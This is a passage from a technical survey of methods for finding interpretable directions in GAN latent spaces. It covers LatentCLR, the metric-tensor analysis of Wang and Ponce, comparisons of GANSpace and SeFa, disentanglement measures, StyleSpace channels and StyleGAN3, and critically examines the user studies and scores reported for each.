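| Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Learning the directions helped a great deal on the digits and anime faces, but on PGGAN's celebrity faces the learned directions did little better than random ones. The most surprising result was on BigGAN, where changing one coordinate of z at a time did nearly as well as using the trained directions. This is probably because each coordinate of BigGAN's z acts at only one depth, whereas a random direction affects all depths. Consistent with this explanation, most of the interpretable coordinates altered colour or texture, while most of the interpretable random directions were zooms.

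The BigGAN results also cast doubt on the reasoning behind the method. The reconstructor recognised random directions 76% of the time and single coordinates only 66%, yet people found the coordinates far easier to interpret. At least for this model, how well the reconstructor recognises a change is evidently not a good measure of how easily people can name it.

One direction, which nobody had specified in advance, turned the background of BigGAN's images white and left the main object in place. Voynov and Babenko used it to label the background in generated images, then trained a separate network on these labels to find the main object in real photographs. On a standard benchmark, the network's mean error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was competitive with other methods that used only category labels. "Background removal" is therefore a fairly accurate name for what the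 direction does.

### LatentCLR: the same change from every starting point

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, also looked for distinguishable directions, but compared features inside the generator instead of training a network to compare images. For each of N codes z_i and each of K directions, they computed the change that the edit causes at a chosen layer:

$$f_i^k = G_f(z_i^k) - G_f(z_i)$$

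Here z_i^k is the code after edit k, and G_f is the generator up to that layer. An important direction, by their criterion, causes similar changes whatever the starting image, and different changes from the other directions. A contrastive loss expresses both conditions:

$$\ell(z_i^k) = -\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(f_i^k,f_j^k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l\neq k}\exp(\text{sim}(f_i^k,f_j^l)/\tau)}$$

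The function sim is the cosine between two vectors, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar pairs. Training increases the numerator, which compares the same edit on different images, and decreases the denominator, which compares different edits.

LatentCLR can use one fixed direction for each edit, or it can compute the step from z with a matrix or a small neural network, so that each image gets its own step. But an edit computed this way has no single vector to interpret. Using a network, Yüksel and colleagues found three different kinds of smile in StyleGAN2.

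Their user study covered 32 directions that they had trained on BigGAN's images of the bulbul, a songbird. A hundred participants each saw ten images with their edited versions. On average they gave these answers:

| Question | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an obvious change in content? | 17.43 | 7.43 | 5.75 |
| Is the change semantically meaningful? | 14.37 | 10.03 | 6.21 |

Yüksel and colleagues summarised this as 82% of the directions being meaningful and 80.59% causing an obvious change. Those percentages count every "maybe" as a yes, and they appear to be swapped. When only clear answers are counted, participants found about 45% of the directions meaningful and saw an obvious change in about 54%. The study included no random directions for comparison, so it cannot show how much of this result came from training. Most of the directions, including zoom and background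 removal, also worked on other ImageNet categories.

The contrastive approach has since spread beyond GANs. *DiffEx* (2025) applies it to the latent space of an encoder paired with a diffusion model, to find the changes in microscope images that most affect a classifier's prediction.

### How fast the image changes in each direction

SeFa measures how strongly the first layer responds to a step. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, extended the question to the whole generator. Let φ be the features that LPIPS uses to compare images, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of φ(G(z)) with respect to z. A small step δ changes the features by approximately Jδ, so the squared LPIPS distance between the old and new images is

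$$d^2(z, z+\delta) \approx \lVert J\delta\rVert^2 = \delta^{T}H(z)\,\delta,\qquad H(z)=J^{T}J$$

H is the metric tensor of the generator at z. It converts a step in latent space into a distance between images, which depends on the step's direction as well as its length. The image changes fastest along the top eigenvector of H. Finding this eigenvector is the same calculation as SeFa's, with the derivatives of the entire network in place of A.

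Wang and Ponce computed H at many random codes in each of several generators, and counted how many eigenvectors account for 99% and 99.9% of the sum of the eigenvalues:

| Generator and space | Dimensions | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, z and class vector together | 256 | 10 | 53 |
| BigGAN, z only | 128 | 29 | 88 |
| PGGAN faces, Z | 512 | 57 | 167 |
| StyleGAN2 faces (512 pixels), Z | 512 | 7 | 17 |
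| StyleGAN2 faces (512 pixels), W | 512 | 153 | 345 |
| StyleGAN2 cats, W | 512 | 23 | 57 |

By this measure, ten of BigGAN's 256 directions account for nearly all the change, including changes from one category to another. Within a category, the number is 29 of 128, which is still small. Z and W also differ greatly in StyleGAN2. Most of the unevenness in Z comes from the mapping network, and the path from W to the image spreads the changes over many more directions.

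These counts make the generators look simpler than they are. Each eigenvalue is the square of the speed at which the image changes along its direction, so a direction with 1% of the top eigenvalue still changes the image a tenth as fast as the top direction. Many such directions could produce visible changes that matter to a person while adding little to the sum of the eigenvalues.

Because H depends on z, the fast directions at one code might be slow at another. Wang and Ponce checked this by taking the eigenvectors at one code and measuring how fast they change the image at a second. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between these rates and the second code's own eigenvalues averaged 0.93 in BigGAN and 0.87 to 0.90 in the W spaces, but only 0.62 to 0.73 in StyleGAN's Z spaces. Using one list of directions for all images is therefore a reasonable approximation in BigGAN and in W. Shuffling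 the trained weights within each layer made the eigenvalues more equal in most of the models, so the unevenness comes largely from training.

Because of the slow directions, two directions can be almost at right angles and still do the same thing. Suppose u adds a hat and v, a slow direction, does nothing visible. Then u + v also adds a hat, but if v is long, u + v may be nearly perpendicular to u. This is another reason, besides the glasses that appeared in InterFaceGAN's age edits, not to treat right angles as evidence that two attributes are separate.

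The metric tensor also helps explain why different methods often find similar directions. Wang and Ponce compared its eigenvectors with the directions that Voynov and Babenko had found and named in PGGAN. Each named direction aligned with one to three eigenvectors, all among the top 60 of 512. When they removed the components outside the top 60 from two of the directions, the edits looked much the same. So the methods agree fairly well on which part of the latent space visibly affects the image, but less on how to divide it into separate directions.

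### Comparisons between the methods

Ren, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, compared several methods on StyleGAN2 models of simple computer-generated or photographed objects for which the true factors, such as colour and viewing angle, are known. They trained an extra encoder for each method and scored it by the mutual information gap, which is high when each factor affects one coordinate much more than any other. These are averages over 25 runs, with standard deviations:

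| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.136 ± 0.006 | 0.121 ± 0.048 | 0.163 ± 0.065 |
| SeFa | 0.083 ± 0.024 | 0.307 ± 0.124 | 0.183 ± 0.081 |
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.086 ± 0.029 | 0.168 ± 0.056 | 0.097 ± 0.057 |

GANSpace scored highest on the cars and lowest on the coloured shapes, where SeFa scored more than twice as high. None of the three rules for importance was best on every dataset, and all the scores were far below 1. Ren and colleagues' own contrastive method, DisCo, scored higher on all three datasets (0.179, 0.512 and 0.222).

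The older methods performed similarly on real faces. Ren and colleagues' score for clean editing was 0.517 for GANSpace, 0.534 for SeFa and 0.549 for Voynov and Babenko's method, compared with 0.591 for DisCo. In Shen and Zhou's own comparison, users preferred SeFa to GANSpace in 59% of cases. But Yüksel and colleagues found that GANSpace was much better than SeFa at removing smiles. GANSpace lowered the average smile score from 0.74 to 0.05, LatentCLR to 0.11 and SeFa only to 0.50. Such results depend heavily on step size, and the same step length has different effects in different methods.

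Later papers that introduce a new method usually show that directions found by older methods change several attributes at once. In *Self-supervised Enhancement of Latent Discovery in GANs* (2021), SeFa's zoom direction for cars also changes their type and colour. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022) tested the top ten directions from GANSpace and SeFa and found that edits to gender, age or glasses also altered the background, the position of the face or its highlights. In *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024), GANSpace's gender direction for faces also changes age, and LatentCLR's age direction also changes gender. The comparisons in each paper favour its new method, and many rely on selected images, but they consistently show that this mixing is common.

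GANSpace is still a standard reference. *LatentGandr* (2026) cites it as evidence that GAN latent spaces are highly structured, and contrasts them with diffusion models, which lack such clearly defined axes.

### Names that come afterwards

In all these methods a person names each direction after seeing the edited images, so chance and wishful thinking can easily influence the name. GANSpace offers 512 components for StyleGAN2, and a user can apply each one to any consecutive range of its 18 layers. There are 171 such ranges, which gives 87,552 possible edits before the user decides how far to move. Some of these would probably look like "white hair" even if the components were no more meaningful than random directions. A striking edit shows that the generator can make that change, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm's rule for importance tends to find concepts unless the paper also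 reports the failures and a random baseline.

Wang and Ponce included such a baseline in a study with 185 participants and four GANs. They compared the ten fastest directions with the ten slowest, and with random directions at right angles to the fastest fifteen. Participants saw each edit on five images.

| Directions | Saw a change | Consistency across images (1–9) | Difficulty of describing it (1–9) |
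|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest ten | 93.5% | 6.72 | 4.91 |
| Random | 89.8% | 6.42 | 4.82 |
| Slowest ten | 48.5% | 6.12 | 5.69 |

People found the fastest directions slightly more consistent than the random ones, but the two sets did not differ significantly in how hard they were to describe (P = 0.5). The random directions had the advantage of steps five to ten times larger, because their effects would otherwise have been harder to see. The metric tensor therefore finds directions that need less movement to produce a visible change.

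In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) tested whether people describe a direction in similar terms without seeing its name, as they should if it stands for one clear concept. Using a BigGAN trained on photographs of places, they collected ten descriptions from crowdworkers for each of 600 GANSpace directions and 600 random ones. The crowdworkers agreed slightly less about the GANSpace directions than about the random ones. Similarity in meaning, as scored by a language model, was 0.343 for GANSpace and 0.375 for random directions, and a score based on shared words and phrases was 8.24 and 8.86 respectively.

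This is the most direct evidence against naming components after the fact, but the differences are small and reported without error bars. The 600 GANSpace directions probably included many minor components that nobody would have chosen to name, and Schwettmann and colleagues did not restrict the directions to selected layers. People used more distinct words for the GANSpace directions (2,975, against 2,316), so these directions may have shown a greater variety of changes, which would make agreement harder.

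Schwettmann and colleagues then proposed a way of naming that can fail a test. They generated 1,280 directions, each of which altered the features of a chosen layer as little as possible, and showed their effects in four kinds of scene: cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets. This produced 5,120 descriptions. Most mentioned several things at once, such as snow, a darker sky and a colder look, so the researchers assumed that each direction was roughly the sum of one direction per word. They recovered the directions for the words by regression:

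$$\min_E \lVert WE-D\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert E\rVert^2$$

Each row of W records which words appear in one description, and the matching row of D is the direction people were describing. Each row of E is the new direction for one word. The second term keeps E small so that rare words don't get extreme directions.

New participants then saw an image they had no description for, along with four edited versions, and picked the version that they thought matched a given word. They were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and did better than chance for 94% of the words. Among the most common words, accuracy was 79% for attributes such as colour and brightness, 64% for objects, and 47% for changes of geometry such as "angle" or "smaller". In cottage scenes, everyone picked the right image for "green", but only 20% did for "building".

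## Style spaces and how disentanglement is measured

Every search method described so far has produced some directions that change several attributes at once. This may be due to the methods or to the spaces they search. If age and glasses are mixed in Z, no single direction in Z will change one without the other for every face. In 2018 Karras and colleagues argued that Z has to be entangled in this way and that W does not have to be. Researchers have since compared Z, W and S, mostly on faces, and S has scored best for disentanglement.

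### Why Z has to be entangled

The argument has three premises:

1. Codes in Z come from a fixed distribution, usually a Gaussian, which training cannot change.
2. A well-trained generator produces each combination of attributes about as often as it occurs in the training data.
3. Some combinations are rare or missing in real training data.

The earlier example of a training set without long-haired men shows how entanglement follows, and the step is easy to calculate. Suppose that masculinity and hair length were both linear functions of z, each with an average of zero. They would then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the share of images with above-average values of both would be

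$$P = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two attributes. With no correlation, a quarter of the images would show long-haired men. At ρ = −0.5 it would still be a sixth. The share reaches zero only at ρ = −1, where masculinity completely determines hair length and there are no longer two attributes to separate. This is why the mapping from Z to the image has to bend.

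The first premise does not hold for W. If masculinity varies along one side of a square and hair length along the other, the mapping network can fill three corners and leave the fourth empty, and both attributes can still vary along straight lines.

This shows only that W can be disentangled. Karras and colleagues also hypothesize that training favours a disentangled W, because realistic images are easier to generate from a disentangled code. The empty corner is also a problem for editing, because adding hair length to a man's w moves it into a region where the generator has had little or no training. *SC2GAN* (2023) also found eyeglasses and age entangled in W. It rebalances the distribution by generating images for the sparse regions and projecting them back into the latent space.

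The mapping network may not be essential. *StyleGenes* (2023) replaces it with a learned set of discrete codes, whose positions and density can also change during training. Attributes in the generated faces were about as correlated with each other as when a mapping network was used, but the codes predicted the attributes much more accurately. This suggests that the benefit comes from the freedom to choose a distribution, whichever component provides it.

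Karras and colleagues also point out that artificial datasets hide the problem, because they contain every combination of attributes equally often. Scores on such data, including some that Ren and colleagues used to compare search methods, may not hold for photographs.

### Perceptual path length

Karras and colleagues devised two measures to test their argument. Perceptual path length is based on blending from one code to another. In an entangled space, features that neither end image has may appear halfway. For W the measure is

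$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,d\Big(g(\text{lerp}(f(z_1),f(z_2);t)),\; g(\text{lerp}(f(z_1),f(z_2);t+\epsilon))\Big)\right]$$

Here f is the mapping network, g is the rest of the generator, and lerp is a straight-line blend between two vectors. The position t is random, ε is 0.0001, and d is an LPIPS-style perceptual distance computed on the face alone. The average covers 100,000 samples. In Z, the blend follows an arc instead.

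Because d grows with the square of a small step, dividing it by ε² gives the squared speed at which the image changes. Squaring penalises sudden changes. If a total change of 10 is spread evenly along a path, the speed is 10 throughout and the score is 100. If the same change happens within one tenth of the path, the speed there is 100, and the score, which is the average squared speed over the whole path, is 1,000.

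These are the results for faces. Lower values are better in every column. "Endpoints" means the researchers measured the speed only at the two ends of each path. The last column shows the second measure, linear separability.

| Generator | Space | Path length | Endpoints only | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
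| Traditional, with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN without noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| StyleGAN without mapping network | Z | 283.5 | 285.5 | 9.88 |
| Full StyleGAN | W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

The mapping network shortened the path in both designs, from 412.0 to 324.5 in the traditional generator and from 283.5 to 234.0 in StyleGAN. But without noise inputs, StyleGAN's W had a longer path than the traditional generator's Z. Much of StyleGAN's advantage on this measure therefore comes from the noise, presumably because w no longer has to determine the position of every hair. Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator also made its Z far more entangled, which fits the idea that once W exists, there is little pressure for Z to be disentangled.

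In W, the endpoint values are lower than those for whole paths. Karras and colleagues expected this, because a straight line between two valid vectors can cross regions that no z maps to. In Z, which has no such regions, the two values are almost equal.

A short path length does not prove disentanglement. *OOGAN* (2019) notes that the measure does not show whether a smooth change mixes several factors, and that a coordinate with no effect gets the best possible score. In *The Hessian Penalty* (2020), a generator with 12 latent coordinates was trained on scenes with one true factor of variation, and all but one of the coordinates ended up with almost no effect. That was the right outcome, but path length would improve just as much if a generator switched off coordinates needed to represent the data.

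During StyleGAN's training, path length slowly rose while FID kept improving. Karras and colleagues concluded that improving the images had made the representation more entangled, and asked whether this was avoidable. More varied images could also lengthen the path, so the rise suggests greater entanglement but doesn't establish it.

### Linear separability

The second measure asks how well a flat boundary predicts each attribute, much as InterFaceGAN does. Karras and colleagues generated 200,000 faces, labelled them with a classifier for each of 40 attributes, and discarded the half about which the classifier was least confident. They then fitted a linear SVM to the remaining codes. If X_i is the side of the boundary and Y_i is the classifier's label, the score is

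$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i\mid X_i)\Big)$$

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left about the label once the side of the boundary is known. Perfect boundaries give a score of 1. The exponential exaggerates differences. The table's scores of 170.29, 10.78 and 3.79 correspond to average entropies of about 0.128, 0.059 and 0.033 per attribute.

Rare attributes score well almost automatically. If 1% of the faces wear a necktie, the entropy is only 0.056 even when the boundary gives no information. The measure also treats each attribute separately. If the same boundary perfectly predicted both age and glasses, both would contribute zero, even though crossing it would always change both. A good score means that attributes are easy to read from the code, which is necessary but not sufficient for clean linear editing.

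### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed a more detailed set of scores in 2018. It starts with a probe that predicts K attributes from a code c of L numbers. Let R_ij be the importance of number i for predicting attribute j, scaled so that the importances for each attribute add up to 1. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give these definitions:

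$$D_i = 1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

$$C_j = 1+\sum_{i=1}^{L}R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij},\qquad I_j = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a_j,f_j(c))\big]$$

Disentanglement, D, is 1 if each number matters for only one attribute, and 0 if each matters equally for all of them. It is the average of the individual numbers' scores, D_i, each weighted by that number's overall importance. Completeness, C, is 1 if each attribute depends on only one number. Informativeness, I, is 1 minus the error ℓ of the probe f_j in predicting attribute a_j. Both C and I are averaged over the attributes.

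These scores depend on the choice of coordinates, but latent directions do not. Suppose a code has two numbers, c₁ = smile + age and c₂ = smile − age. Each number matters equally for both attributes, so D and C are both 0. A linear probe still recovers both attributes perfectly, and moving along the direction (1, 1) changes the smile without changing age. A space can therefore have the lowest possible disentanglement score and still contain directions that change one attribute without affecting the other.

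D also penalises a number for being even slightly important to other attributes. With ten attributes, a number with 82% of its importance on one attribute and 2% on each of the others scores only 0.62. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) gives a similar example that scores 0.6, and argues that a number should score high if it reflects one attribute well and all the others equally poorly.

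The choice of probe also matters. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) takes the importances from boosted decision trees, trained on 10,000 examples and tested on 5,000, while the original proposal used linear models or random forests. Eastwood and colleagues added a score called explicitness, which is high if a simple probe gets the best result. Larger codes have an advantage on this score. In their tests on photographs of simple objects, codes of 10 and 500 numbers were almost equally informative (0.99 and 1.0), but explicitness rose from 0.72 to 0.93.

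All these scores need labels. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a geometric alternative, Distortion, which measures how much the main directions of variation differ from one code to the next. It correlated strongly with a label-based disentanglement score. But distances in a latent space can be misleading. *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2021) compared 600 pairs of celebrity photographs and found that their distance in W+ did not match how different they looked.

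### StyleSpace: one channel at a time

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) used the three scores to compare StyleGAN2's latent spaces, then studied the style channels one by one. At 1024×1024 pixels, StyleGAN2 has 9,088 style channels. Of these, 6,048 scale feature channels in the main convolutions, with 512 per layer in the early layers and 32 in the last. The other 3,040 belong to small side layers, called tRGB, that convert features into colours at each resolution. Changing the tRGB channels altered only colour, and none had a local effect.

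To compute the scores, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and ran 40 attribute classifiers on them. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common, and used only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 2% of faces for each. They trained the probe on half of these examples and tested it on the other half.

Scores between 0 and 1 are hard to picture, but they can be roughly converted into counts. An attribute spread evenly over n latent numbers has a completeness of C = 1 − log_L n, so n = L^(1−C). Similarly, a disentanglement score of D is equivalent to K^(1−D) attributes per latent number. The last two columns below use these conversions.

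| Space | Numbers | D | C | I | Numbers per attribute | Attributes per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 138 | 11 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 15 | 5 |
| S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 3 | 2.4 |

The conversion also corrects for a bias in completeness. An attribute spread evenly over ten numbers would score 0.63 in W and 0.75 in S, only because S is larger. The difference between 15 numbers and 3 is still considerable. None of the spaces is likely to reach a D of 1 here, because the attributes are correlated. For example, a channel that makes a face more female will probably help to predict lipstick.

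In a separate comparison of W+ and S, Wu and colleagues used images made by giving each layer an unrelated w. These images looked less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use. S again scored higher than W+, with a D of 0.63 against 0.54 and a C of 0.81 against 0.64.

The low scores for W depend partly on the choice of coordinates. Rotating W and reversing the rotation in the linear maps that follow would leave every image unchanged but could change D and C. Wu and colleagues also explain that single coordinates of W and W+ change several attributes because each number in w affects the styles of whole layers. In S, each number belongs to one feature channel, so its axes are part of the generator's structure. The scores therefore show that the axes of S are better disentangled than those of W, but not whether W contains equally disentangled directions that aren't aligned with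 its axes.

#### Channels for one region

Wu and colleagues found channels that affect a particular region, such as the hair, as follows:

1. Generate an image and compute how strongly each point of it would respond to a small change in channel u. The result is a 32×32 gradient map.
2. Use a segmentation network to label each point as hair, mouth, background and so on.
3. Keep the strongest points of the gradient map, as many as the region M_c has, and measure the overlap.
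4. Repeat this for 1,000 images and keep the channel if the same region usually comes first and is at least twice as frequent as the runner-up.

The overlap score for channel u and region c is

$$OC_{u,c}=\frac{|(G_u>t_{u,c})\cap M_c|}{|M_c|^{2}}$$

where G_u is the gradient map and t is the cut-off. The square in the denominator favours small regions, in which a good match is less likely to be an accident. Unlike a probe, this procedure measures how the image responds to the channel, so it is evidence that the generator uses the channel there.

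In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels (30.9%) passed the test for local channels, most of them in the middle layers. About a third of these affected clothes and a fifth affected hair. The car model had 913 local channels (15.3%), which mainly affected windows and wheels, and the bedroom model had 421 (7.8%), which most often affected the bed. The researchers used one segmentation network for faces and another, with different categories, for cars and bedrooms, so these percentages are not strictly comparable.

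A local channel may still have no effect that a person can name. Wu and colleagues examined the most localised face channels for nine regions and judged 62 of the top 90 (ten per region) meaningful, and 103 of the top 180. They judged all of the top ten channels meaningful for eyebrows and for background, but only four of the top ten for ears. Those four separately controlled details such as the ear's shape, its visibility and the presence of an earring. As with GANSpace, the people who judged the channels had developed the method, although these counts do include the failures.

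#### Channels for one attribute

A second method starts from a few images that have the desired attribute, such as grey hair. It expresses each channel's value in these images as a number of standard deviations from the average over all generated images. If μ_u and σ_u are the mean and spread of these values for channel u, its relevance is

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

A channel that averages three standard deviations above the overall mean in images of grey-haired people, with a spread of 0.5 standard deviations, scores 6, while one that averages one standard deviation above the mean, with a spread of one, scores 1.

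Wu and colleagues tested this on 26 attributes with 1,000 examples each, and checked the top 30 channels by hand. For 16 attributes they found at least one channel that changed the attribute cleanly, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel did so. Channel 286 of layer 11 controlled grey hair, and channel 501 of layer 6 controlled smiling. Channel 479 of layer 12 controlled both black and blond hair. Eight channels controlled bangs, each for a different style.

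Finding a working channel often took far fewer examples than the thousands InterFaceGAN used. In tests on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 20 images were enough to place a working channel among the top five more than 92% of the time, when the search was limited to channels active in the right region.

The method found no clean single channel for the other ten attributes, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Some of these attributes are mixtures. The method found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, which all correlate with age, but none for age itself. StyleGAN2 can therefore add wrinkles without glasses, even though age edits in W mix the two. Other failures were due to the search, which missed arched and bushy eyebrows even though the region method had found a clean channel for each.

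#### Are edits in S cleaner?

To compare edits fairly, Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency. They adjusted every edit until the classifier's raw score for the target attribute t had moved by the same amount, which avoids the step-size problem in earlier comparisons. They then measured the unwanted changes:

$$\text{mean-AD}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1k\sum_{i\neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

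Here Δl_i is the change in the raw score of one of the k other attributes, and σ(l_i) is that score's standard deviation. The metric uses changes in the scores because the scores themselves were unreliable. For example, the lipstick classifier could recognise lipstick on a woman but miss it on a man.

On 3,000 images, editing single style channels caused less unwanted change than InterFaceGAN and GANSpace for gender, grey hair and lipstick at every strength tested, and it altered the person's identity less. This is stronger evidence for S than the table of scores because it concerns edits and not just predictions. But it covers only three attributes, each of which has a single channel that controls it well.

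S also has the advantage of allowing style combinations that W cannot produce. A vector w has only 512 numbers, so changing one of the 9,088 style channels in S nearly always gives such a combination. A clean edit in S therefore shows what the generator's layers can do, but not that its ordinary images vary in that way. This freedom also causes trouble in inversion. Wu and colleagues reconstructed photographs most accurately in S, then W+, then W, but later edits looked most natural in W, then W+, then S. They got a good compromise by using a trained encoder to get a starting point in S and refining it for only 50 steps.

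### Choosing a varied set of channels

Nobody wants to look through 9,088 channels, and many of them do similar things. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* treats the choice as a problem of coverage. It changes each channel in 128 images and compares the resulting difference maps, then groups channels that change similar parts of the picture into clusters. It looks for a small set P of channels that maximises

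$$F(P)=\sum_{i\in V,\,j\in P}\text{sim}(i,j)+\lambda\sum_{k}\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\in C_k\cap P}r_i\Big)$$

V is the set of all channels, C_k is a cluster, and r_i is the reward for channel i, measured as the average change in LPIPS that the channel causes. The first term favours channels that resemble many others. The logarithm in the second term reduces the value of each additional channel from the same cluster. Suppose one cluster has channels with rewards of 5 and 4, and another has a channel with a reward of 3. After choosing the 5, adding the 4 would raise the second sum by log(10/6) = 0.51, while adding the 3 would raise it by log 4 = 1.39, so the weaker channel from the new cluster is the better choice.

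This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity, and it guarantees that an algorithm which always adds the channel that raises F most will reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible F. The guarantee applies only to F, and channels that score well may still be hard to name. The diversity term clearly matters, because without it the top 25 face channels covered only two regions.

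In a study with 25 participants, the top ten channels scored 4.32 out of 5 for disentanglement, against 2.91 for SeFa and 2.46 for GANSpace. For meaningfulness they scored 4.20, against 3.26 for SeFa and 3.45 for GANSpace. Part of this lead comes from using S, as the paper says of disentanglement, so the comparison does not isolate the search method. Comparing the search with Wu and colleagues' region method, which also uses S, is more informative. Participants rated the new selection of hair channels 4.35 for diversity and the region method's selection 2.68. The region method was not designed for diversity, so this mainly confirms that the clusters correspond to visible differences. Like Wu and colleagues' methods, the search considers only single channels, so it leaves out attributes such as age that need several.

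### StyleGAN3: newer but not easier to interpret

In StyleGAN2, fine texture tends to stick to fixed positions in the picture while the face moves. StyleGAN3 (2021) was redesigned to prevent this. It replaces the constant 4×4 grid with a pattern of waves that the first style vector can shift and rotate, and it always uses 16 layers. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues, 2022) tested whether StyleGAN3's latent spaces were as disentangled as StyleGAN2's. All the generators were trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, but one version of StyleGAN3 used "unaligned" photographs, which had not been rotated and centred.

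| Generator | Space | D | C | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| StyleGAN2 | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleGAN2 | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | Z | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | W | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
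| StyleGAN3, unaligned | S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

W became more entangled by both measures. Its completeness of 0.43 means that each attribute depended on the equivalent of about 35 numbers, up from 15. The result for S was mixed. With aligned photographs, each channel was more specific to one attribute, but each attribute depended on the equivalent of about 9 channels instead of 3. These figures come from one trained generator per row, without error bars. The classifiers were trained only on aligned faces, so Alaluf and colleagues had to straighten the unaligned ones before scoring them.

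The example edits agree with the scores. InterFaceGAN's smile direction was more entangled in the unaligned model. StyleCLIP's mapper, which works in W+, often changed the background when the prompt specified only an angry face. StyleCLIP's global directions in S preserved the background and the person's identity much better, and they also worked on animals and landscapes. W+ was less robust than in StyleGAN2. Combining unrelated vectors gave such unnatural faces that Alaluf and colleagues could not compute reliable scores for W+.

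StyleGAN3's new control over position is not fully disentangled either. The first vector sets most of the shift and rotation, but changing only the second also rotated the face and changed its shape and eyes. StyleGAN3 solved the texture problem it was designed for, but its W space became harder to interpret.

### W and S in 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies these spaces to more specialised images, which rarely have ready-made attribute classifiers. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) adapts Wu and colleagues' relevance score to monkeys. It averages the score over facial expressions to find the five style channels most relevant to each facial movement.

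Genetic data offer an unusual check on latent directions, because the generator is not trained on them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Genotype-Phenotype Gap with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, trained generators on images of human retinas, pigeon eyes, rice plants and pigs. They used PCA or independent component analysis to find directions in each layer of W+, measured how far each individual's image lay along them, and looked for genetic variants that correlated with these positions. In a simulation with two known heritable traits and random changes of lighting, the method located the right variants.

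For the retinas, they used 420 directions and genetic data from 76,829 people, and found 106 regions of the genome with significant associations, 22 of them new. One direction in the pigeon model gradually changed white irises to coloured ones and was associated with a mutation already known to affect iris colour. These associations are good evidence that some directions correspond to real biological differences.

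But a direction associated with a gene can represent more than one trait. One retinal direction made the back of the eye paler and its blood vessels more visible, wider and more complex. The associated genetic region was already known to affect both pigmentation and measurements of retinal vessels. Liu and colleagues suggest that paler tissue makes the vessels easier to see. If so, the direction combines these traits because they are linked in real eyes, and separating them would make the model less faithful to the biology. A direction in the pig model changed fat, body length and the curve of the back together, but it is less clear whether these traits are linked in real pigs or only in the generator.

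Disentanglement is less ambiguous to measure in images with known settings. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) measured how much information each layer's vector in W+ holds about gloss, colour, lighting or artistic style after accounting for the other factors. Without this correction, a layer could appear to represent gloss merely because gloss varied with lighting. The study found the factors clearly separated across layers.

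Other researchers no longer rely on W being disentangled. Mitcheff, Khan and Czajka (2025), in *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations*, trained a version of StyleGAN2 on iris scans. When they made an iris sharper, its shape changed too. They therefore searched for a new code w step by step, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_k \mathcal{L}_k\big(a_k(G(w)),t_k\big)+\mathcal{L}_{id}+\tfrac12\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$$

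The first term moves each measured attribute a_k towards its target t_k, the second preserves the identity of the eye, and the third keeps w close to the starting code w₀. A penalty for changes of shape solved the problem with sharpness. The approach needs no clean latent direction, but it can protect only the properties that someone measures.

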